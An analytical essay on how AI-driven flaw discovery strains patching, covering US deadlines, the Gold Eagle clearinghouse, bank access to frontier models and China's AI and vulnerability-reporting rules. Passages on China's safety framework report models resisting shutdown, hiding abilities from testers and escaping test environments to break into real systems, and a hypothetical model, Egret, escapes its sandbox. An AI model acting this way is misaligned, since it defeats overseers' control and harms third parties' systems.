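CISA's directive sets deadlines for agencies to fix flaws. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, agencies must ask whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, whether it would give the attacker control of the system, and whether attackers are already using it. If the answer to all four is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. Less dangerous flaws can wait longer. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1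 per cent of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, expects frequent three-day deadlines and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December, to comply. FedRAMP (2026) set the same date for its own rules, which may help banks that use the same cloud companies as the federal government. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, said that India and Britain had issued guidance similar to CISA's.

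### Why faster discovery can slow repairs

A flaw goes through five steps before it stops being a danger to a bank:

1. Discovery: a person or a model finds what looks like a flaw.
2. Validation: someone confirms that it is real, that nobody has reported it before, and how dangerous it is.
3. Disclosure: the finder tells the software's maker privately, directly or through a coordinator.
4. Repair: the maker writes and tests a patch.
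5. Installation: each owner installs the patch, or protects the machine in some other way if it cannot be patched.

AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws far more than the installation of fixes. CyberScoop quotes figures from Verizon, a US telecoms company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches. In 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that CISA listed as already being used by attackers, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose to 43 days. These figures predate Mythos Preview, so slow installation was a problem before the new models arrived.

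Owners who install every patch immediately can still be attacked before a patch exists. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Until a patch is available, owners can only limit the damage, for example by disconnecting a system or watching it more closely.

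An invented example shows what happens when flaws are found faster but the capacity to repair them stays the same. Suppose three people maintain a payment program and together have 120 hours a week for security work. Checking a report takes two hours and repairing a real flaw takes ten. At first they get ten reports a week, all real and new, so checking takes 20 hours, repairs take 100, and nothing has to wait.

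Then outsiders start searching the program with AI and send 40 reports a week. Half describe real, new flaws and half are duplicates or mistakes, but the team has to check each one to find out which. Checking now takes 80 hours a week, which leaves time for only four repairs.

| Situation | Reports a week | Hours spent checking | Repairs a week | Real flaws waiting after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
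| Before AI | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Outsiders search with AI | 40 | 80 | 4 | 160 |
| Outsiders search with AI, and someone else checks the reports | 20 | 0 | 12 | 80 |

The team works as hard as it did before AI but now repairs fewer flaws. If the reports stopped after ten weeks, it would need more than 13 weeks of uninterrupted repairs to clear the backlog. Having someone else check the reports triples the number of repairs, but the backlog still grows by eight flaws a week.

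The order of repairs also matters. Suppose that five of the 20 real flaws each week are dangerous. A team that can repair 12 flaws a week can fix all five immediately if it starts with them, leaving only less urgent flaws in its backlog. If the team can repair only four a week, it falls behind on the dangerous flaws even when it ignores everything else.

In practice, makers can increase their repair capacity by hiring people or using AI to write patches, and the record patching of 2026 shows that some have done so greatly. But this leaves much of the work to their customers, who have to install the patches. If the invented team repaired all 20 flaws a week, every bank using its program would have twice as many fixes to install as before. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, told Kutler and Weldon that most institutions have no one clearly responsible for the speed of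 repairs and no way to sort so many flaws.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

To help with this backlog, Section 2(d) of US Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and infrastructure operators could take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to coordinate searches for flaws to avoid duplicate work. It was also to confirm which flaws were real and help decide which to repair first and how to distribute the patches.

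The administration announced the initiative, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to collect and rank flaws from many industries, but gave no figures. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the initiative mainly coordinates work on flaws and does not order companies to fix them. Companies do not have to report flaws to it either, whereas China requires software makers to report flaws in their products to the state.

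Anyone can report a flaw, even anonymously, through a website called VINCE. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs the site for the government, according to the law firm Steptoe. On 14 August CISA described the software that handles these reports. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it checks them and looks for duplicates, and reports that qualify become cases on VINCE, where coordinators work with the maker of the flawed software. People who find flaws can still report them directly to the maker, and companies keep their own procedures.

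Removing duplicate reports of flaws is useful. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse that did this well and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value". Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, was less worried about false reports, because people have become better at using these models to separate real flaws from imaginary ones. Better models do not prevent duplicates, though, because people who search the same program with the same model may well find the same flaw.

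The bigger doubts are about whether the programme has enough staff and will receive enough reports. Moussouris said the institute's coordination centre has too few analysts for a programme of this size, and that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. That would only move the backlog from the software makers to the clearinghouse. Most people who find a flaw will also continue to tell the maker first, so Gold Eagle will see only a small share of flaws. Lorenc thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting, so it can advise a water company on which of several hundred patches to install first.

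Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for a new body. He argues that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and that the administration should rebuild the agency after cutting its staff and partnerships. Moussouris adds that the Treasury lacks the trust that researchers and software makers have built with the coordination centre over decades. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell security products, and Lorenc's company, Chainguard, has its own coordination project, Athena, so neither is a neutral judge of a government service. Moussouris's criticism still seems fair, because the Treasury knows banks well but has not been responsible for coordinating software repairs for hospitals or water companies.

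A central record of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to spies, because anyone who broke into it could learn about weaknesses in many programs without having to find them. The government could reduce this risk by keeping the details of each flaw only until it is repaired, but a shortage of analysts would make that harder.

In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised companies in September to check their protection against lawsuits before sharing information with Gold Eagle. The main federal law providing that protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

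Some infrastructure bodies joined anyway, including WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among American water companies. It promised in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* to pass useful information on to its members. It is impossible to judge from the launch announcement whether any of this has made repairs faster. Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline early, "or nobody will ever know if this helped."

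### Which defenders got Mythos

In April, whether a bank could use Mythos Preview depended mostly on Anthropic and on the bank's country. Anthropic had named only one bank with access, JPMorganChase, through Project Glasswing. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley then said they had access too, and Sims and colleagues reported from unnamed sources that Bank of America and Citigroup were also testing the model. Senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European bank with access.

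The US government was not among the first to get access to the model either. The Treasury's technology team was still trying to get it in mid-April, American Banker reported, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their dispute over military use.

Some banks without access asked whether Anthropic had given JPMorganChase an unfair advantage. Bowman later said that banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get the model but that it was right to limit access for now.

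The complaint is strongest for software that a bank has written for itself. If JPMorganChase finds a flaw in its own payment system, only JPMorganChase and its customers benefit from the repair, but other banks also benefit from a patch to an open-source program they use, once they install it. A bank also gains little from an attack on a rival if the attack spreads. At the end of May, when British banks still had no access, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that banks are so "heavily interconnected" that a purely national approach would not work.

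Broadridge, which supplies technology to much of the financial industry, joined Glasswing when Anthropic expanded it in June. A small bank with no security researchers could do little with Mythos itself, but it benefits when its supplier uses the model well. Giving the model to such suppliers first would probably protect more banks than giving it to a few more large banks. The US export order later that month set foreign partners back.

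Section 2(c) of the June executive order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations need staff who can act on the results as much as they need the models. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, made a similar argument about the volunteers who maintain open-source software, who lack the budgets of big security teams. He warned in April that attackers might have an early advantage if access stayed with those who had "the cash and the headcount".

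Since November, any bank with suitable hardware has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. A bank that Anthropic turned away in April can now search its own code with a model of that strength without Anthropic's permission. But criminals can download it too, so selected defenders no longer have the exclusive access to such a model that they had for months.

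### The warnings of April and June

In *AI cyber threats* (2026), a letter to business leaders published on the government's website on 15 April, British ministers Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis wrote that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals and that AI was changing this. They added that AISI had found Mythos Preview "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model it had tested. *Building cyber resilience*, from the CBI, Britain's main business lobby, lists the ministers' three requests: that company boards treat cyber risk as a top priority, that companies adopt recognised security standards, and that they follow guidance from sources such as the NCSC.

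The following week the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services. It described the same model as only "incrementally more capable" than earlier ones, but asked for continued investment in defence. Both descriptions are defensible, because Mythos Preview had just completed AISI's test on a simulated company network but failed its test on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. A newer version had completed the second test by May, so power and water companies could not take reassurance from the failure for long.

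On 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies jointly warned that they expected frontier models to change both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), published by Australia's signals intelligence agency, summarised the main danger as less time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to be widely available within the year, even though AI companies were restricting access, and noted that they cited no classified evidence.

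Neither the letter nor the joint statement was binding. The June forecast has held up well on availability, since the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out five months later.

### Have attacks risen?

The number of flaws found in firms' systems is a poor measure of how often those firms are attacked. Kutler and Weldon cite the testing firm Synack, which found 3,215 flaws at its financial customers in 2025, 6 per cent fewer than in 2024. The share that it rated high or critical rose from 28.6 to 31.4 per cent, but because the total fell, the number of these serious flaws rose only from about 980 to about 1,010.

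In May, security practitioners thought governments had overreacted, and Reuters reported that the risks looked smaller than officials had first feared, according to *Security Experts Pour Cold Water On Claude Mythos Hacking Apocalypse*. Anthropic had given a limited group access to Mythos Preview only a month earlier, so it was too soon to expect much effect on crime.

In November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which mainly exploited familiar weaknesses. This is the best evidence so far, but the phrase does not give a rate, and investigators cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI. The agency may also have found more such attacks because it was looking harder for them. Still, it sees many incidents, and the most likely explanation is a real increase in simple attacks.

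The attackers were using familiar weaknesses, which recognised security standards are meant to remove. If anything, this supports the advice in the ministers' letter. None of this is evidence of the wave of attacks on banks through newly discovered flaws that finance officials feared in April.

The practitioners' scepticism is a weak reason to wait, however, because defences take so long to improve. CISA gave agencies 180 days to meet its new deadlines, and AISI estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in four to seven months. An organisation that starts preparing when a dangerous closed model appears may finish only around the time that anyone can download an equally capable one. If it waits for clear proof that attacks have risen, it will almost certainly be late.

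## How China regulates AI models and software flaws at home

In China, a company must put a chatbot through a security review and register it with the state before the public can use it. American companies face no such requirement. Since 2021, companies in China have also had to report flaws in their own software to the government within two days of learning about them. China therefore already has compulsory powers of a kind that the US Congress is still debating. But the chatbot review mostly checks the content of a model's answers, and foreign analysts suspect that China's security services exploit some of the flaws companies report.

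The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content and is the lead regulator of AI services. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) collects reports of software flaws. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the main civilian intelligence service. The table lists the rules in order of legal force.

| Rule | Legal force | Who does what | Does it reach cyberattack capability? |
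|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, amended version in force since January 2026 | Statute | The state supports AI research and improves its monitoring of AI risks | No new duty for developers |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding regulation | Providers of public services assess and file them before launch | Hardly, as the assessment is mainly about content |
| Software vulnerability rules, 2021 | Binding regulation | Makers report flaws in their products to MIIT within two days | They cover flaws, including those AI finds, but not models |
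| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidelines | Developers improve their ability to detect, stop and undo improper actions by agents | Partly |
| Emergency-response standard, 2025 | Recommended practice | Service providers grade, handle and report incidents | Briefly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Developers, service providers and users manage a long list of risks | Yes, in detail |

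The weaker a rule's legal force, the more it has to do with cyberattack capability.

### What a company must do before launch

In October 2025, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 commits the state to supporting research, providing data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening safety oversight. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, notes that the article creates no binding duties for developers and does not address the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. Another part of the law bans breaking into networks and supplying programs made specifically for that purpose. This ban would apply to someone selling attack software, but a general-purpose model is not made specifically for attacks.

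The main duties come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the CAC, both before launch (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

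A company that builds a model without offering it to the public in China does not have to do either. A group of Chinese lawyers and industry experts, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, defended this approach in *Science* in 2025. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, they argued that regulating services while exempting research and open-source releases helps innovation. They also recommended more caution with frontier models, because misuse of open-source ones could create "extreme risks".

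TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, describes the assessment in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024). The document lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. To pass, the model must give acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer.

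A model could get a perfect score on all of these tests and still be able to break into a company network, because none of them includes a network to attack. The questions it should refuse may include requests for help with hacking, since hacking is illegal, but those would test only the model's safeguards.

Enforcement also concentrates on content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's stricter enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. According to a commentary from the University of Cologne, the rules for AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional relationships) require a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. User numbers are a sensible trigger for harms that grow with an audience,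 such as addiction or rumours, but a poor one for cyber risk, because a single skilled user can do great damage with a model that hardly anyone else has tried.

### Agents and incidents

The guidelines of May 2026 cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the CAC issued them jointly with other authorities. Developers are to get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list risks including software vulnerabilities, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and "operational loss of control".

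These duties matter for cyber security because an agent that its developer can detect and stop is less likely to get into someone else's network. But they apply only to agents that act in ways their users did not intend, so they don't cover an agent that attacks a hospital on a criminal's instructions.

TC260 has since gone into more detail in a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Earlier official warnings dealt with individual products, such as the autonomous agent OpenClaw.

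TC260's September 2025 standard for AI emergencies describes how service providers should respond to incidents. It ranks incidents at four levels of severity, based on the importance of the affected service, business losses and harm to society. Providers should prepare response teams, monitor their models, contain incidents and notify regulators of significant ones. A model giving out hacking techniques counts as a "content security" incident, the same category as a model spreading illegal information. Attacks on the AI system itself are in a separate category. The standard contains little guidance on AI systems that attack others.

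### How the safety framework changed

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The newsletter Geopolitechs argues in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The framework is therefore better evidence of what these experts and advisers worry about than of what regulators will enforce.

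The first version of the framework, from 2024, treated cyber attacks and loss of control as largely separate risks. A summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, *AI Safety Governance Framework*, lists "cyberattack misuse" among the risks of applying AI, alongside misinformation. The framework treated loss of control as a more distant risk. According to AsiaOne, it did not rule out that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

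In 2025, TC260 added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before doing these things. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

By September 2026 TC260 had real incidents to describe. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a separate section on threats to cyber security, with three risks:

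- Attack ability spreads, because people can launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, or even build and distribute autonomous cyber weapons.
- Defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks fail against attacks that adapt, and countries' uneven progress in AI upsets the balance between them.
- An agent with a legitimate task breaks its rules, forms the intention to attack without being told to, and breaks into a computer system.

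The agent in the last example needs no self-awareness or wish for power, which makes the scenario much more concrete than the one in the 2024 text and connects loss of control directly to cyber security. TC260 also mentions reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities from testers, or escaped a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores. It names no company, but the break-in fits what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July. Chinese models may present the same problem. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of an AISI test environment in August.

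Loss of control has a wider meaning in China than in most Western writing on AI safety. In commentary reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory interpreted the 2025 framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A Chinese official who warns about loss of control may therefore mean political unrest as well as a model that people can't control. Experts also disagree about how urgent the risk is. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority in late 2025, before the Hugging Face incident, because it considered this unlikely to happen soon.

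The framework is voluntary, but ignoring it would be risky. In a state television interview that the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. A company that needs the CAC to accept its filing has good reason to follow advice drafted under the CAC's guidance.

Courts may give the framework more weight too. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports on a Supreme People's Court opinion under which providers of AI software are liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A victim's lawyer could argue that a company that ignored the framework's warnings about agents had not taken enough care,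 though it is unclear whether judges will accept this.

### Who tests for attack ability

On 13 July a research centre under MIIT invited companies and experts to help build a national safety benchmark for AI models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Automated tests and human reviewers are to check how often a model produces made-up facts or leaks data, and how often jailbreaks succeed.

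None of the six dimensions covers the ability to attack computer systems, although robustness to jailbreaks is relevant to misuse. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's 2024 requirements. MIIT's centre probably started from the same list, which would make the benchmark a more uniform version of the existing content test. A uniform test is useful because companies currently write many of their own questions, but its scores would not be comparable to results from AISI's cyber ranges.

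Other Chinese organisations do look at cyber misuse. The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a lower priority also tested coding models, and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks. CAICT, a research academy under MIIT, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and has identified serious risks in Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT keeps most results anonymous. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also means that a hospital choosing a model cannot find out which ones failed.

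In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported from its own evaluations that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold.

央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the website of China's national radio, includes an official's admission that testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at a CAC technical centre, said there were still no regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components or the strength of models' safeguards. In the same article, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If the spot checks included a cyber range, the state would have a way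 to catch a dangerous model that had passed the content test.

### Two days to report a flaw

The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued China's rules on software vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021. Hardware and software makers must report a flaw in their products to an MIIT platform within two days of learning of it. The report covers the product's name, model and version, as well as the technical nature of the flaw, the harm it could do and how widespread that harm could be. Makers must also repair the flaw promptly and tell affected users how to protect themselves. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, they must tell that supplier immediately.

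The rules encourage outside researchers who find a flaw in a product to report it to MIIT, but do not require them to. They generally may not publish the details before a patch exists, and they may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

The Chinese rule's stated purpose is to reduce security risks by bringing order to the discovery, reporting, repair and publication of flaws. Much of this is standard practice. Most security researchers keep a flaw secret until the maker has had time to repair it, and a central office can warn the owners of other affected products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets an even shorter deadline, 24 hours, for a maker's first warning to the authorities, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese rule also covers flaws that attackers may not yet know about, which are the most valuable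 to an intelligence service.

The rules raise suspicion because officials can learn of a flaw well before it is fixed. If a maker discovers a flaw on day 0, reports it on day 2 and issues a patch on day 30, officials know about it for four weeks while users can do little to protect themselves. In the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) platform could reach organisations connected to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' increased use of zero-days.

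Neither source shows that a particular flaw reported to the platform was later used in an attack. State hackers might have used more zero-days for other reasons, such as better funding or more skilled staff, and Microsoft can count only the attacks that somebody detects. The case against the rules therefore depends on opportunity and motive, but it is still strong because a government that exploited these reports would leave little public trace.

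In November 2018, almost three years before the reporting rules, a researcher from the Chinese security company 360 won a hacking contest in Chengdu with an iPhone exploit. According to *MIT Technology Review* (2021), US officials concluded that Chinese intelligence had used almost the same exploit to spy on Uyghurs before Apple issued a patch the following January. The security services therefore did not need the rules to get hold of a flaw, but the rules give them a more regular supply.

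MIIT has also punished a company that was slow to report. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the world's software uses, and told the volunteers who maintain it. Chinese media reported that MIIT then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. Alibaba had not made Log4j, so Chinese companies learned from the episode to also report flaws in software they did not make, whether or not the written rules require it.

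Some of the organisations that handle software flaws also help write AI standards. AI Safety in China lists Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as chair of TC260's working group on AI safety. One vice-chair comes from China's national computer emergency team and another from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western analysts identify as part of the MSS. Intelligence agencies elsewhere have similar roles. In the United States, for example, the NSA's director sets the threshold for covered models. Specialists in attacks are often the best judges of them, but a foreign company would have reason to hesitate before giving this group details of an unreleased model.

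### What AI discovery does to the reports

In spring 2026, the company 360 claimed that its AI agent had found about 1,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in Microsoft Office. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cyber security at ETH Zurich, has analysed claims like this one on the blog Natto Thoughts. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* describes the claimed ability as approaching the scale of Anthropic's.

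The total comes from a company that sells security products, and it does not show how many of the flaws were dangerous. The company also credits an agent rather than a model alone, so the total is weak evidence of how strong Chinese models were at the time. Anthropic's first figures were hard to check too. The general claim that Chinese companies can use AI to find flaws on a large scale is much easier to believe now that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

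Benincasa's earlier *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024) helps explain why it matters who is told about these flaws. It describes how China's hacking contests and bug bounty schemes have come to supply flaws to the state's own hackers. The rules allow a company like 360 to tell Microsoft about a flaw in Office, and encourage it to tell MIIT too. They bar it from telling a foreign government or coordination centre, so the US clearinghouse Gold Eagle would have to hear about the flaw from Microsoft.

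A simple calculation with invented figures shows how AI could increase the number of unrepaired flaws on the platform. On average, that number equals the number of flaws that arrive each week multiplied by the number of weeks it takes to repair one.

| Situation | New flaws reported each week | Average weeks to repair | Unrepaired flaws on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| AI finds more, repairs keep pace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
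| AI finds more, makers fall behind | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| AI finds more and speeds up repairs | 40 | 2 | 80 |

The reporting deadline barely affects these totals, which depend mainly on how quickly makers repair their products. If China wanted to show that its rules serve defence, it could publish how long makers take to patch flaws and how soon the platform warns other owners.

A larger store of reported flaws would not necessarily give the MSS a proportionate advantage. An intelligence service with a strong model can search for flaws itself, so it will depend less on what companies report. A secret flaw also loses its value faster when many people search the same software with similar models, because somebody else is more likely to find and report it. The platform would still be useful for flaws in products whose code outsiders cannot easily examine. It could also save an attacker the work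 of confirming that a flaw is real.

AI also makes the two-day deadline harder to meet. A company that receives dozens of machine-written reports a week, many of them wrong or duplicates, may not be able to check each one in time. It can either forward unconfirmed reports to MIIT, which fills the platform with false alarms, or argue that it does not "learn of" a flaw until it has confirmed it. After what happened to Alibaba, a cautious company will probably forward them.

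### One model from training to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model called Egret, which is about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company plans to use Egret internally, then offer it as a chatbot, and finally publish the weights.

| Stage | What the company has to do | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No notice to the state under the 2023 measures | Advised |
| Internal use | Report any flaws Egret finds in the company's own products within two days | Advised |
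| Security assessment | Pass the content and refusal tests | Absent for attack ability, though refusals may cover hacking |
| Filing with the CAC | Submit the assessment and wait | Not required, but officials could ask for one |
| Public launch | Label generated content and manage incidents | Advised, with possible spot checks |
| Publishing the weights | No separate approval under the 2023 measures | Advised |

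"Advised" here means that Framework 3.0 lists attack ability as a risk and that officials want testing throughout a model's life. Chinese standards allow the company to hire an outside tester, but no rule in the table requires it to run a cyber test at any stage.

The state may not examine Egret until the company files it, after weeks or months of internal use. China's system would therefore miss a research prototype like the one in OpenAI's July incident, as the American and European systems would, even though China controls launches more strictly.

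Suppose the company also gives Egret access to its computers and tells it to search for flaws. On the third day, Egret finds one in the company's own payment software, which starts the two-day deadline. On the fifth day, it escapes its test environment and enters another company's network. No rule required anyone to check beforehand whether Egret could do this, though the May guidelines advise the developer to be able to detect and stop it. The ban on breaking into networks also applies, but the law was written for people who attack on purpose.

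Some Chinese developers do more than the rules require. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks of extra safety testing, and Concordia AI reported in October that Moonshot had curbed cyber offence in its Kimi models. These voluntary measures have had mixed results, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks that Irregular gave it. Before publishing Egret's weights, the company would also have to consider China's new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI described in October as "not the end of open weight". The American think tank FDD (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry had earlier discussed possible controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

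### The planned AI law

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, but it gave no timetable. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) adds that the legislation is to cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Standards that begin with development could cover systems before launch, including prototypes that can now go untested.

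A general AI law may come slowly. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) reported that the State Council, China's cabinet, had announced that year that it would work towards one. Three groups of scholars have since written unofficial drafts, but the government has mostly added AI provisions to existing laws. This has let it act quickly on problems such as labelling and companion chatbots, whereas ministries would have to agree on who is in charge under a general law.

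China could require a cyber test without waiting for that law. TC260 could add one to the standard used for the security assessment, and the CAC could reject filings without it. TC260's priorities for 2026 already include agent safety and safeguards, and at the working group's first meeting in March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". It would be harder to run realistic cyber ranges for every company that wants to file a powerful model, and to extend the test requirement to models that companies keep in-house or release only as weights.

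## What China's official statements say and how to read them

China's planned AI law has no timetable, so officials' speeches and articles are the best guide to what the law might contain. These statements differ on how dangerous AI is. In mid-September 2026 Beijing dismissed American warnings of AI catastrophe as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). At about the same time, the head of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) cited two American models as signs of a growing danger to Chinese infrastructure. Two months later a Party journal published a warning that AI might threaten human survival. Someone who read only one of these statements could conclude that China's leaders were calm, hostile or alarmed.

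### Who is speaking

Foreign reports often attribute all such statements to "China" or "Beijing", but they carry very different weight. From most to least authoritative, the usual sources are:

1. A speech by the top leader, Xi Jinping. Officials and editors copy its sentences for months afterwards.
2. A minister's signed article. It shows what one ministry wants, and other ministries may disagree.
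3. An essay in a Party journal. The editors thought it safe to print, but it commits no ministry to anything.
4. A ministry spokesperson's answer. It gives the government's position on one dispute.
5. A state media report. It shows what the state wants a particular audience to know.
6. A think-tank scholar's article or interview. The scholar may be testing an official idea or just giving an opinion.
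7. Unnamed officials quoted abroad. They may be franker than a minister in print, but readers cannot check who they are or why they talked.

This order ranks texts by authority rather than honesty, since the leader's speech is also the most carefully drafted. A text's authority depends on whose position it states. China's list of what Xi and President Trump agreed in September therefore has the government's authority, even though Xinhua, the state news agency, published it.

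Readers of any official text can ask who its audience is, what comes first, what is new, and what is missing. Comparing the wording with earlier texts usually reveals the most, because officials repeat approved phrases for years and a new one stands out. Omissions are easier to misread, since they mean something only when the author had a reason to raise the subject.

### One word for safety and security

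English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety, which is about models causing harm by accident or on their own, from security, which is about hostile people. Mandarin speakers usually use one word for both, 安全 (*ānquán*).

In July 2026 Xi asked a conference in Shanghai how to ensure 安全 when algorithms take part in decisions ("当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？"). The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), translates 安全 as "security", while the newsletter Sinocism's version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety". Both translations are correct, but "security" might make a reader think of spies, and "safety" of faulty software.

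The surrounding words often show whether 安全 means safety or security. 国家安全 always means national security, while 安全 in a phrase about risks to human survival is closer to what English speakers call safety. Sometimes the author intends both meanings or has no need to choose. An English headline about China wanting "AI safety" may therefore refer to a text that is mostly about censorship or foreign spies.

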